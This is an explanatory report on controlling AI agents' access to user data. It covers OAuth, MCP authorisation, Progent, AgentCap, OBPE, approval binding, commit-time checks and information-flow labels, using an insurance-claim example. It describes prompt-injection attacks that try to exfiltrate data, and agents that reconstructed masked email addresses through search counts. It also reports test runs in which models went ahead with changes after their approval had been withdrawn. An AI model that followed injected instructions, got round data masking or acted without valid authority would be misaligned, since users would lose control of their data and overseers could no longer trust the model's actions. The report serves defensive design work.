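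AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* leaves access decisions to the services that store the data, and describes the agent as "an orchestrator, not a gatekeeper". In its example, sales and finance staff share one assistant. When a salesperson asks a question, the assistant exchanges that person's signed identity token for temporary credentials marked "sales". AWS's access rules then reject any request made with those credentials for finance records in the database. The assistant has no database access of its own. Salesforce, an outside service in the example, applies its own rules to each user.

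Internal documents are an exception because the agent's own code adds the department filter, which AWS acknowledges is weaker. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* repeats AWS's main claim in its headline, but the claim applies better to the database and Salesforce than to these documents.

The AWS approach also checks the user's identity but not what the task requires, so a mail provider that relied on it would still release the letters from the divorce lawyer.

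Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a reference design from the network company Cloudflare, ties an agent's access to its task. When a task starts, the system selects the permissions that the user and the agent service both hold and that an approved template allows for that kind of task. It then applies the rules of the data holder and the organisation. Nothing that happens during the task can widen the agent's access, but reading protected data can narrow it.

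Silverlock's example is a finance agent that may contact a payment processor's support desk. The system blocks that contact before the agent receives a protected settlement report. An injected instruction to attach the account history to a support case then fails, even though the agent could have opened a case earlier. A separate check on network traffic blocks any attempt to connect to the desk directly. The insurance assistant would need a more permissive template, since it has to send a medical letter to an outside company after reading it.

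### Measured results

AWS and Cloudflare publish no measurements, so their statements about what these designs prevent are vendor claims. The other three designs have test results, all from simulated services. AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench (ASB) and InjecAgent are benchmarks in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. The OBPE test instead counts a failure when protected data reaches the model, a protected value appears in the answer, or a forbidden change takes place.

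| Design and test | Model | Attacks or failures, without and with the control | Tasks completed, without and with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | 73.6% → 59.6% in a rerun by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao |
| Progent, ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | Described as comparable |
| AgentCap, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentCap, AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
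| AgentCap, InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
| AgentCap, InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |
| OBPE, own test | Four models | 57.6% → 0.2% | 79.1% → 60.9% |

The completion figures for Progent and AgentCap come from runs under attack. The security gains are large in every row, but the results in each row depend on who wrote the policy and for which tasks.

In the Progent tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposed expansion, to imitate a careless user. The attack success rate still fell to 1.0%, so the policies GPT-4o wrote were good enough to block most attacks on this benchmark without anyone refusing an expansion. The rate was 2.5% when the first policy was frozen for the whole task, and zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions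 to make.

Shi and colleagues report that agents could still finish their tasks under Progent, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that they finished substantially fewer. They attribute the loss to Progent's generated policies, which often limited arguments to values the model had anticipated and so blocked legitimate calls. But they wrote AgentCap's policies by hand, using the benchmark's tool descriptions and user tasks, and fixed them before the test. The comparison is therefore partly between policies written by people who had read the tasks in advance and policies that a model had to write for each task as it came. They also ran each condition only once, so a difference of about a point means little.

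The drop in completed tasks under OBPE overstates the loss of permitted work. The policy denies the request in ten of the 71 tasks and holds it in two, and the scoring counted all twelve as unfinished. Agents completed 90.0% of runs on the five tasks that needed no intervention and 71.7% on the 54 where OBPE altered the request or the answer. Five tasks are too few to show how often OBPE would interfere with ordinary work. The share of runs that finished permitted work without a leak rose from 22.0% to 58.9%, as graded by a language model.

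The failure rates also need careful reading, because scenarios with more variants counted for more. When the researchers weighted every scenario equally, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9. The researchers work for Redpanda, a data company that uses the same design in production, and they built the simulated services and the tasks, but they published the prototype so others can check it.

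### How policies are written, and what goes wrong

*ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based checker for agents, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness". A decision point applies its rules consistently, so a wrong rule or a missing exception produces the wrong decision every time.

Most people can't write in a formal policy language, so developers increasingly have language models translate ordinary sentences into rules. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, tested this on 372 sentences. They counted a translation as correct if it compiled, passed a style check, allowed a request it should allow and refused one it should refuse. A single prompt produced correct translations for 15.3% of the sentences. The rate was 50.3% with a pipeline that split each sentence into parts such as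 subject, action and condition, then checked and repaired the generated code.

Even the better method failed on about half the sentences, and the test is more lenient than it sounds, because a policy can handle two sample requests correctly and still misstate what the author meant. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy found four recurring errors that a compiler does not catch. All four would matter in the insurance claim:

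- The model leaves out the active rule behind a prohibition. "The assistant must not read psychotherapy notes" becomes a general default of refusal, and a broader rule that allows clinic records then lets the notes through.
- It drops a condition. "May read bank transactions for this claim" becomes "may read bank transactions".
- It replaces a particular person with a role, so that a rule for the assigned case handler at the insurer covers every case handler.
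- It forgets the default refusal. A request that matches no rule then gets no answer, which some enforcement points may treat as permission.

Software can find some of these faults before anyone uses the policy. AgentCap includes an analyser that looks for dangerous combinations of permissions and for rules that contradict each other. In a customer-service policy, it found that no agent could use the permission to delete a customer, because one rule required an earlier step that another rule excluded. Such an analyser can't check whether the user wanted a given rule.

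Access rules can also come from records of past tasks. Silverlock proposes software that suggests removing a permission if many successful runs never used it, and adding one if refusals keep stopping legitimate work. He warns that an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and that an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency. A person therefore reviews each suggestion, and approved changes apply only to later tasks.

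To apply good rules, the decision point also needs information it may not have. To hide a diagnosis, for example, it needs a description of the clinic's reply that shows which field contains the diagnosis. *If Agents Were Angels* cites a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers, of which only 234 declared their output format. For the rest, someone has to write a description and keep it up to date.

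Filtering can also mislead the agent. If OBPE withholds two of the clinic's three letters, the assistant may tell the claimant that the clinic sent only one. A warning that something is missing would prevent this mistake but reveal that the other letters exist.

### Calls that escape the check, and permitted calls that do harm

An external access check can block only the actions that pass through it. Users can run Progent as a proxy, an intermediary between the agent and its tools, without changing the agent's code. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy cannot control tools that are built into the agent. If the insurance assistant had its own web browser, it could upload the surgeon's letter through a web page without calling the mail tool, and the proxy could not block the upload. A developer can close this gap by building Progent into the agent, but the developer then controls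 the check.

Other designs place the check at a lower level of the system, where more of the traffic has to pass. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser's web requests, and AgentBound, which confines the programs that offer tools to an agent. These catch actions that a check on tool calls would miss. But a network request contains less information about its purpose than a tool call does, so it may be hard to tell a claim form from any other upload.

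Checking each call separately can also miss what several calls add up to. If a bank limits the assistant to one month of transactions per request, twelve permitted requests still yield a full year. Surapani and colleagues name limits on such accumulation as one of the two main unsolved problems in their review of 89 sources.

In one run of the OBPE tests, for example, the policy masked email addresses in the results, but the agent could still use them as a search filter. It asked how many records had an address containing "@partner" and got two, then tried "yara" and "singh" and got one each. The counts revealed parts of an address that the agent never received. In four other runs, agents worked out a full hidden address from a person's visible name and the organisation's usual address format.

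Some harmful actions need no unusual tool calls. Progent doesn't cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task requires, and Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who gets an agent to favour one product among several valid options. Progent also wouldn't stop the company itself from steering users, for example by having the agent recommend a physiotherapist who pays for referrals. The directory search is legitimate, and the recommendation is only text in the reply, so neither breaks a rule.

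AgentCap's list of purposes does not close this gap. The model declares the purpose, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao state that the declaration proves nothing about the model's motives. The list only prevents a token issued for one declared purpose from being used for another.

### Who administers the policy

All these designs make the access decision outside the model. Whether they also constrain the developer depends on who can edit the rules, who holds the credentials and who runs the software that enforces the decision.

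One option is for the assistant's developer to run the decision point, which allows or denies each tool call. Every call passes through the developer's harness, so the decision point can detect when the assistant has read bank statements and is about to email them to a stranger. It can also stop a forged message, a mistaken payment or a sub-agent that acts outside its assigned task. But the developer's own engineers can still add an exception for the advertising department. Signed tokens don't prevent this, because a developer that holds the signing key can issue a token to itself.

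An organisation may be in a better position than the claimant. If a hospital licenses a model and runs its own gateway, the company that trained the model can't edit the hospital's rules, although patients still depend on the hospital to set and enforce them.

If the data holders decide who gets access, the bank and the clinic each apply their own limits, so they can refuse the advertising department no matter what the developer's software requests.

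But each data holder receives only the calls addressed to it. The bank cannot stop the assistant from emailing permitted transactions to a stranger, because that call goes to the mail provider. The mail provider receives an ordinary message from an authorised assistant and may be unable to tell that the attachment came from a bank. The bank also cannot verify that a request serves the claim, since it learns about the task from the developer, if at all. The arrangement does not protect the user from the developer when the developer is the data holder, as Amazon is for its customers' shopping history.

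The user could instead choose a third party, such as the company that already manages their passwords. That company would hold the credentials for the mailbox, the clinic and the bank, and would run both the decision point and the enforcement point. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar design called SUDP, in which a custodian holds the credentials, checks what the user approved and carries out the matching operation itself.

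The third party would see calls to every service, as the developer's gateway does, so it could stop the bank statements from going to a stranger. It could also refuse the advertising department, as the bank can, because the developer can't edit the third party's rules. This works only if the data holders accept its requests and the assistant has no other route to the data. If the claimant has also connected the bank account directly to the developer, the developer can bypass the third party. An assistant that runs entirely on the developer's servers may not let users route its tools through an outside company.

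The third party also becomes a risk. It controls access to the claimant's medical, financial and private correspondence, so a break-in there could expose all of it. It may also have commercial interests, so the user would need some assurance about how it behaves.

A third party can enforce access rules, but someone still has to set them, and leaving that to users is difficult. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked participants to set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, then to supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 and "allow" rules let through the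 other 15. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a third party would have to supply sensible default rules as well as store the user's own.

None of the three arrangements limits what the developer does with a letter after its release, but they can be combined to control the release. The bank could set the maximum access, the user's chosen company could narrow it to the claim, and the developer could add its own protection against manipulated calls. The order in which the software checks their policies then matters. In OBPE, the agent's policy can always tighten what the data holder allows. Progent also accepts policies from several parties, but it checks the highest-ranked one first and stops if that policy explicitly allows or forbids the call. If the developer's policy ranked above the user's and had a rule allowing the advertising department's searches, Progent would allow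 them without checking the user's ban.

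## How users grant, confirm and withdraw authority

A bank can hold an assistant to tighter limits than its customer only if it can tell the two apart. If the customer gives the assistant their bank password, the bank sees an ordinary login and lets the assistant do everything the customer could, including transfer money. The bank's records attribute the assistant's actions to the customer, who cannot withdraw its access without changing the password. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by staff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes sharing passwords as a common way to give agents access.

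Some companies instead give the agent a shared service account, a login with broad permissions that it uses for everyone. Biometric Update gives the hypothetical example of Emily, an employee who asks an AI assistant at work for access to a dashboard. If the assistant makes the change through an admin account, the log shows that account and not Emily's request, so nobody can later tell who requested or approved the access. If a clinic's assistant used a shared account that could open every patient's file, only the assistant's own software would prevent one patient's request from exposing another patient's records.

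### Delegation with OAuth

OAuth is a set of standards that lets a user give one service limited access to their account at another without sharing the password. In the insurance claim it would work like this:

1. The assistant's harness sends the claimant's browser to the bank's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens for the bank. The request lists the access the assistant wants.
2. The claimant signs in on the bank's page, which shows the request. The password goes only to the bank.
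3. If the claimant agrees, the bank sends the browser back to the assistant with a short code.
4. The harness trades the code for an access token. It must also supply a secret that matches a value it sent in step 1, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it.
5. The harness attaches the token to each request for transactions. Before returning any data, the bank checks who issued the token, whether it has expired and what it permits.

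An access token may last only minutes, but the bank can also issue a refresh token, which the harness uses to get new access tokens without asking the claimant again. The grant can therefore last much longer than any one access token.

OAuth traditionally describes access with scopes, short labels such as "read transactions", which would cover the claimant's whole account history. According to NIST, concern about coarse scopes led to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that lets an application request one action on one resource, for example reading payments to the clinic from one account. The bank has to support that level of detail and enforce it on every call.

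With another extension, Token Exchange, the harness presents the user's token and its own credentials to the authorisation server and receives a new token that names both the user and the agent. The bank can then apply rules to the agent that don't apply to the user, such as a ban on transfers.

The harness can repeat the exchange when it hands part of the job to a sub-agent. The table shows what the two tokens might contain, using invented details and plain-language field names.

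| Field | Assistant's token | Sub-agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The bank's authorisation server | The bank's authorisation server |
| Valid at | The bank's transaction service | The bank's transaction service |
| On behalf of | The claimant | The claimant |
| Acting party | The insurance assistant | The form-filling sub-agent, started by the insurance assistant |
| Action | Read transactions | Read one transaction |
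| Resource | Payments to the clinic since 1 March, from one account | The payment to the clinic on 14 March |
| Expires | 15 minutes after issue | 2 minutes after issue |
| Bound to | The assistant's cryptographic key | The sub-agent's cryptographic key |
| Further delegation | Allowed, with equal or narrower access | Not allowed |

The "bound to" field protects against the use of stolen tokens. Anyone who obtains an ordinary bearer token can use it, and according to a NIST paper, agents' tokens and keys are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. The sender of a bound token must also prove that it holds the matching key.

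Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a broker that issues narrowed, bound tokens like these. They simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions and assumed that an attacker had taken over the sub-agent. The sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions with a copy of the main agent's unrestricted token, but only 1.5 on average with a narrowed one. With the narrowed token, its reach depended on its task and not on how much else the system contained. That finding is more useful than the size of the gap, which means little because it depends on the size of the environment they built. They also examined three popular agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none narrows authority by default. Dantuluri and Sundi both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

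The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens in the test, but it accepted a stolen token when the attacker could also present the identity of the agent that owned it. The developer can always do this, because it holds the assistant's key. If one of its engineers used the assistant's token to look up the claimant's payments to the clinic, the bank would see a normal request from the assistant. OAuth therefore limits what the developer can obtain from the bank, but not which of the developer's employees or programs obtains it. A sub-agent's narrower token adds no protection against the developer, which still holds the wider one.

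### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents now access outside data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) found that 16 of 22 leading technology and AI companies use MCP in their own products. The part of the harness that calls an MCP server is called the client.

The latest revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) came out on 28 July 2026 and was still current in September, according to WorkOS's vendor guide *What is MCP authorization?* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) presents stronger authorisation as one of the revision's main changes.

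Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) keeps authorisation optional. Servers that agents reach over the web should use OAuth if they support authorisation. Servers that run on the user's machine should instead take credentials from their environment, which in practice often means a key in a settings file.

When a server uses OAuth, each token works only at that server. The client must name the server when it requests the token, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other server. A dishonest restaurant-booking server therefore couldn't use a token it received from the assistant to get letters from the clinic's server.

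The protocol also lets an agent start with little access and ask for more, a feature listed among its November 2025 changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025). If the assistant requests a document its token doesn't cover, the clinic's server refuses and lists the missing scopes. The client then asks for a new token with those scopes and all the ones it requested before. The claimant doesn't have to approve everything at the start, but permissions accumulate. By the end of the claim, the assistant's token might cover letters, test results and invoices, although no single step needed all three.

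The July revision mainly addresses confusion between authorisation servers. When a reply identifies the server that sent it, the client must check that this is the server it meant to contact. The protocol's maintainers expect to strengthen this check later by requiring servers to identify themselves in every reply. The Agentic AI Foundation says the revision also reinforces an existing rule against using credentials from one authorisation server at another.

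None of this covers what happens when one agent hands work to another. Dantuluri and Sundi found that the July revision does not narrow authority at each handover or record the chain of agents. Kochar and colleagues describe a travel assistant that passes a user's name and dates to a travel agent's software, which passes them on to a hotel's agent and a booking system. The user typically knows only about the assistant, so a consent page that names it gives them little information about who will end up with the data.

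Whether MCP protects the user from the developer depends on who runs the server. If the clinic runs both the MCP server and the authorisation server, the developer can't expand its own token's permissions. But the developer could run an MCP server that holds the clinic credentials and forwards requests. The program presenting the token and the program checking it would then both belong to the developer.

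### NIST's work on agent identity

A data holder also needs a reliable way to identify an agent, and no agreed method exists yet. The US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example security systems with industry, took up the problem in February 2026. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract for a conference talk scheduled for November, reports over 600 formal responses.

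The NCCoE project is still at an early stage. Its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.) The centre has published a summary of the responses and an online collection of resources, but it is still gathering views on whether to build a demonstration. The concept paper is not a standard, and no company has to follow it.

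The proposed demonstration also concerns agents in enterprise settings, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's summary. An employer can register each agent it runs and give it its own credentials. But an insurer or bank has little control over the agents its customers use, and NIST's authors acknowledge that it may struggle to distinguish such an agent from a person, especially if the customer has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance, which develops sign-in standards, is in the early phases of developing agent credentials tied to a user's identity. NIST's authors expect people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

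### What an approval has to cover

A grant sets limits in advance, while an approval covers one action. Before an assistant submits an insurance claim, the claimant needs to see the insurer's address, the completed form and every attachment, and to know whether they can take the documents back. The claimant could not tell from a button that reads "Send documents to insurer?" that the assistant had attached a letter about a blood test instead of the surgeon's letter.

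In Biometric Update's example, Emily sees exactly what the assistant will submit. When she confirms, the system records the assistant, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, filing a single request for viewing access. Her approval expires if the assistant doesn't use it. The assistant has to ask again before requesting a different dashboard or a higher level of access.

Real products have failed to tie approvals to the actions that follow. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories from three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all for faults that the vendors have since fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something that the approval had never covered. One product ran a command with arguments it had not shown the user. Another asked the user to approve a plugin at one fixed version, then ran whatever code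 was on a branch with the same name. In the other five, something changed after the user's approval. For example, someone could rewrite an approved script before the agent ran it. Santos-Grueiro selected the advisories for this kind of fault, so they show that it occurs in widely used software but not how often.

Some developer frameworks leave the same gap. LangChain matches approvals to waiting actions by their position in a list, and OpenHands runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither checks again, when the action runs, whether the approval still applies. OpenAI's Agents SDK instead looks up a decision tied to a fingerprint of the action's arguments, a short code that changes if any argument changes. For the insurance claim, the fingerprint would have to cover the contents of each attachment. If it covered only the file name, someone could still replace the document under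 the same name, as with the rewritten script.

An approval also provides no protection if the agent can give it itself. An agent that operates the claimant's browser can click "Approve", and one that runs under the claimant's account on their computer can act as the claimant in other ways. For risky actions, Biometric Update recommends a confirmation that the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey or a face check that detects a live person.

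The agent may also ask the user for their credentials. MCP's elicitation feature lets an agent request more information from the user during a task. NIST warns that an agent could use it to request a password and then impersonate the user. MCP's documentation advises against using elicitation for sensitive information, but a user who sees a plausible request may not know that.

### How agents ask, and how people answer

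Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. Most of the commercial agents interrupted users often. ChatGPT's chat mode asked users to approve every action covered by a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. Claude and Codex also asked for approval by default, but appeared to let a language model review some actions, and users could see little of how it decided. The researchers couldn't set any permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode operates.

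The commercial agents come from only two companies, and the researchers could observe their behaviour but not their code. Of the 21 proposals, 12 tried to reduce the work of setting permissions, 11 defined their rules formally and 12 enforced them without relying on a model's judgement. None fully achieved all three. The commercial agents did better in letting users change their permissions later, which most of the proposals overlooked. Only one proposal treated the agent's provider or platform as a possible adversary.

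Frequent prompts lead to careless answers. NIST compares such prompts to a known attack on sign-in systems, in which criminals send a person repeated login requests until the person accepts one to make them stop. An agent that asks too often has a similar effect without any attacker, because users learn to click "Allow" to keep the task moving.

One response is to predict what the user would have answered. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it should share in a range of situations. They then built a system that predicts a person's decisions from their earlier answers and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time. With no earlier answers from the person, its accuracy was 66.9%, and answers from one to four requests raised this by 10.8%. Accuracy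 rose to 94.4% when the system made only high-confidence predictions, but this left other decisions open.

At 85.1% accuracy, the system makes about three wrong decisions in twenty. That figure counts all errors equally, though some do more harm than others. If the system wrongly withholds the surgeon's letter, the assistant can ask the claimant, but nobody can take back a psychotherapy note once it has been wrongly released.

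The predictions also depend on the quality of the earlier answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and a follow-up survey of 115. The practitioners were fairly comfortable with low-risk access within clear limits, but much less comfortable with sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions or anything outside the task. How closely they checked an agent depended partly on time pressure and on how much they trusted it. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may reflect fatigue.

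This is a problem for automated permission because a commercial system would learn from people who were trying to get something else done, and it could learn to repeat the approvals they gave without reading. The participants in Wu, Yang and colleagues' study, by contrast, had come to make decisions about sharing data. The software practitioners knew more about computers than most users, yet they were often unsure what their agents did out of sight. An insurance claimant would probably find it even harder to tell what an agent was doing.

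Standing rules that people write themselves may not solve this. Salerno and colleagues report that in Yan's experiment with 113 participants, such rules stopped fewer excessive actions than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model.

A better compromise may be to automate only the decisions that are easy to correct. An automated reviewer could refuse a request or refer it to the user, but not release a medical letter on its own. Routine reads within the bank's limits would need no prompt. NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves a series of actions together. The claimant could approve one plan to read the clinic's letters, find the payment and send both to the insurer. Anything outside the plan would need a new approval.

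None of these methods settles who designs the request. Usually the developer does, and it chooses the wording, the default answer and how often to ask. It could add a line about sharing data "to improve services" to the screen where the claimant approves the claim. Kochar and colleagues point out that consent screens on the web often push people towards agreement, and that companies define purposes this broadly. Wu, Yang and colleagues place their prediction system in the agent's own software and assume that software is trustworthy. A developer with an interest in the data could adjust the same system to release more.

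With OAuth, the bank designs the consent page, so the developer can't change the description of what the claimant is granting. But the developer still chooses how much access to request and what to tell the claimant before sending them to the bank. For other approvals, an independent company that holds the user's credentials could show the request and collect the answer, so that the developer couldn't reword the question or answer it for the user.

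### Withdrawing a grant

The assistant's settings may offer a button to disconnect the bank. If the claimant uses it, the developer has to delete the tokens it holds, and the claimant can't verify that it has done so. If the claimant cancels the grant at the bank instead, the bank can stop accepting the refresh token, which makes any copy the developer has kept useless.

Even then, an access token the bank has already issued may keep working until it expires, unless the transaction service checks the list of cancelled grants on every request. Sub-agents' tokens need cancelling too, and Dantuluri and Sundi's broker does this automatically when it cancels the token they came from.

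An approval can also stop being valid before the agent acts on it. Suppose the claimant approves the submission, then notices that the clinic has sent a corrected letter and withdraws the approval. By then, the harness has prepared the form. If it checked the approval only before preparing the form, it will send the old letter to the insurer.

To prevent this, Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorisation, a check at the moment when a service makes a change permanent. The service may proceed only if it has a complete justification for that exact action. In the insurance claim, this would have five parts:

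- **Grant:** the claimant's approval still stands.
- **Premises:** the facts behind the approval haven't changed, so the surgeon's letter is still the version the claimant saw.
- **Dependencies:** any earlier step that the submission depends on is complete.
- **Binding:** the recipient, form and attachments are the ones the claimant approved.
- **Eligibility:** nobody has cancelled the task or the sub-agent that is carrying it out.

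All five parts must come from the same justification. Suppose the claimant approves version 1 of the form, corrects it, approves version 2 and then withdraws the second approval. The first approval formally still stands, but for an outdated form. The second refers to the current form, but no longer stands. A careless check that looked for any valid approval and any reference to the current version would find one of each and send a form that the claimant no longer approves. If J is a justification and s is one of its parts, the correct rule is

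∃J ∀s: J satisfies s

In words, a single justification must satisfy every part. The careless check uses

∀s ∃J: J satisfies s

which lets different justifications supply different parts.

The service must also check the justification and make the change in one indivisible step, or the approval could lapse between the check and the change. This is difficult when one company records approvals and another receives the documents, because neither can lock the other's records. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact action. A withdrawal can't stop a reservation that has already been sent. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each company's clock is within ε seconds of a common time, the action can happen up to τ + 2ε seconds after the reservation is issued, or 32 seconds for a 30-second reservation and clocks accurate to one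 second.

### Do agents notice that their authority has ended?

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents would stop without such a check. Five models carried out 18 office-style tasks under instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each task, the approval or a fact it depended on changed. In some runs the agent received no signal, while in others it received a notice or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how often each agent completed the task without valid authority.

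| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The figures for Claude Fable 5 leave out runs that Anthropic's service refused under its cybersecurity rules. The results without a signal overstate how badly the agents behaved, because in many of these runs the agent had no way to discover the change. But 14 of the 36 changes were visible through the ordinary tools, and the four models with complete results each still went ahead in 8 to 13 of those cases.

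The three strongest models almost always stopped when they received a withdrawal notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly checked for one. It used the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12. A company that relies on the model to respect a withdrawal therefore has to ensure that it receives the notice in time. Most of Qwen's failures after a notice happened because it prepared and made the change in one go, before the notice could arrive.

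Commit-time authorisation let no unauthorised change through, but this was certain in advance because the experiment used the same rule to block changes and to judge them. The test is more informative about whether the check blocks legitimate changes. In runs where the authority stayed valid, the check refused none of them. In 42 runs per model, the agent could regain authority, for example by renewing an outdated fact. Between 9 and 30 of these runs ended with an authorised change, depending on the model.

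In a separate test on software projects, agents fixed bugs and then tried to publish the code, unaware that their permission to publish had ended. When the system checked only the code's version, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models published in all 12 runs. With commit-time authorisation they never did, and in 11 of 12 runs they published to a test site instead, which they had separate permission to do. The instructions had mentioned this alternative.

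Ordinary benchmarks can miss cases where an agent acts after permission has been withdrawn. In three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the agent changed the customer's account. Four of the five models made the change every time, and the official scoring gave them full marks because it checked only the final state of the database.

Commit-time authorisation works only if every protected action passes through the check, the policy lists every fact that matters and whoever runs the approval service is honest. If the developer runs that service, the developer can issue an approval that the claimant never gave. If the insurer makes the final check and an independent company records the claimant's approvals, the developer can't forge one alone. The insurer would then reject a claim form that the claimant had withdrawn in time. The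 surgeon's letter would still be on the developer's servers, because the assistant read it before the claimant changed their mind.

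## Controlling where data goes after the agent has read it

Once the clinic has released the surgeon's letter, the assistant can put it into a claim form, an email, a web search or a request to the model's host. The claimant wants the insurer to get the letter, may have to let the model's host see it, and would object to an advertiser seeing it. A policy that checks each call's tool and arguments can block known recipients, but it has trouble recognising confidential content that has been reworded. For example, "customer recovering from knee surgery" reveals the operation without quoting the letter.

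### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches rules to the data itself. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the idea to work by Denning in 1976. In an agent it works like this:

1. When data arrives, the software labels it with its source and the parties that may receive it.
2. Anything made from labelled data inherits the labels of all its inputs. A summary of a letter and a bank record carries both labels.
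3. Before a tool call leaves, the software compares the labels on its contents with the recipient.
4. If the labels exclude the recipient, the data can leave only under a stated exception, such as the user's consent to that disclosure. Security researchers call this declassification.

Let A(x) be the set of parties that may receive a piece of data x. Data derived from x and y may go only to the parties that may receive both, A(x) ∩ A(y).

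Suppose the claimant lets the insurer and the model's host see the diagnosis, and lets the insurer and an accountant see the $1,840 payment to the clinic. The table shows how both items move through the claim.

| Step | Contents | Who may receive them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the hosted model to find the diagnosis in the letter | Diagnosis | Insurer, model's host | Goes ahead |
| Copy the amount into the form on the user's machine | Payment | Insurer, accountant | Nothing leaves |
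| Ask the hosted model to proofread the finished form | Diagnosis and payment | Insurer | Blocked |
| Submit the form to the insurer | Diagnosis and payment | Insurer | Goes ahead |
| Tell an advertiser about "knee surgery" | Summary of the diagnosis | Insurer, model's host | Blocked |

These labels protect confidentiality. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes this from integrity, which keeps untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need reliable input. A confidentiality rule stops the agent from sending the claimant's bank statements to a stranger, while an integrity rule stops it from using the stranger's email to choose the account for a payment. FIDES, a research system that *SPA* describes, labels everything the model has read for both confidentiality and integrity, and checks each tool call against the combined label.

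The second step is difficult with language models because a model reads everything as one long text, and any word it writes may depend on any word it has read. A cautious system therefore has to give every output the labels of everything the model has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the result as label explosion, in which every item carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. An assistant that had read the claimant's medical and divorce letters might then be unable to book a restaurant. The paper suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information each output carries about each source. Another solution is to keep the model from reading data it doesn't need.

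### GAAP

GAAP, the system by Stanley and colleagues that usually runs on the user's own machine, takes the second approach. The model writes a plan as a short program in a simple language made for this purpose, and GAAP runs it. For the claim, the plan might fetch the surgeon's letter, look up the item "policy number" and attach both to the insurer's form. The model can write these steps without seeing the letter or the number, because the plan refers to them by name and GAAP fills in the values.

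GAAP keeps track of the data with four components:

- A private store holds values under names the model can see. The user confirms each entry, so that an agent can't file a social security number as a date of birth and get the wrong permission applied.
- A permissions database records which party may receive which item. If it has no answer, GAAP pauses and asks the user, then saves the decision unless the user permits the disclosure only once.
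- Annotations describe what each tool reveals and to whom. Without them, GAAP might have to ask whether to share every file with everyone reachable by email.
- A disclosure log records what each party has already received. If the insurer later returns a confirmation, GAAP assumes it may contain the diagnosis and applies that label before the assistant can forward it to a friend.

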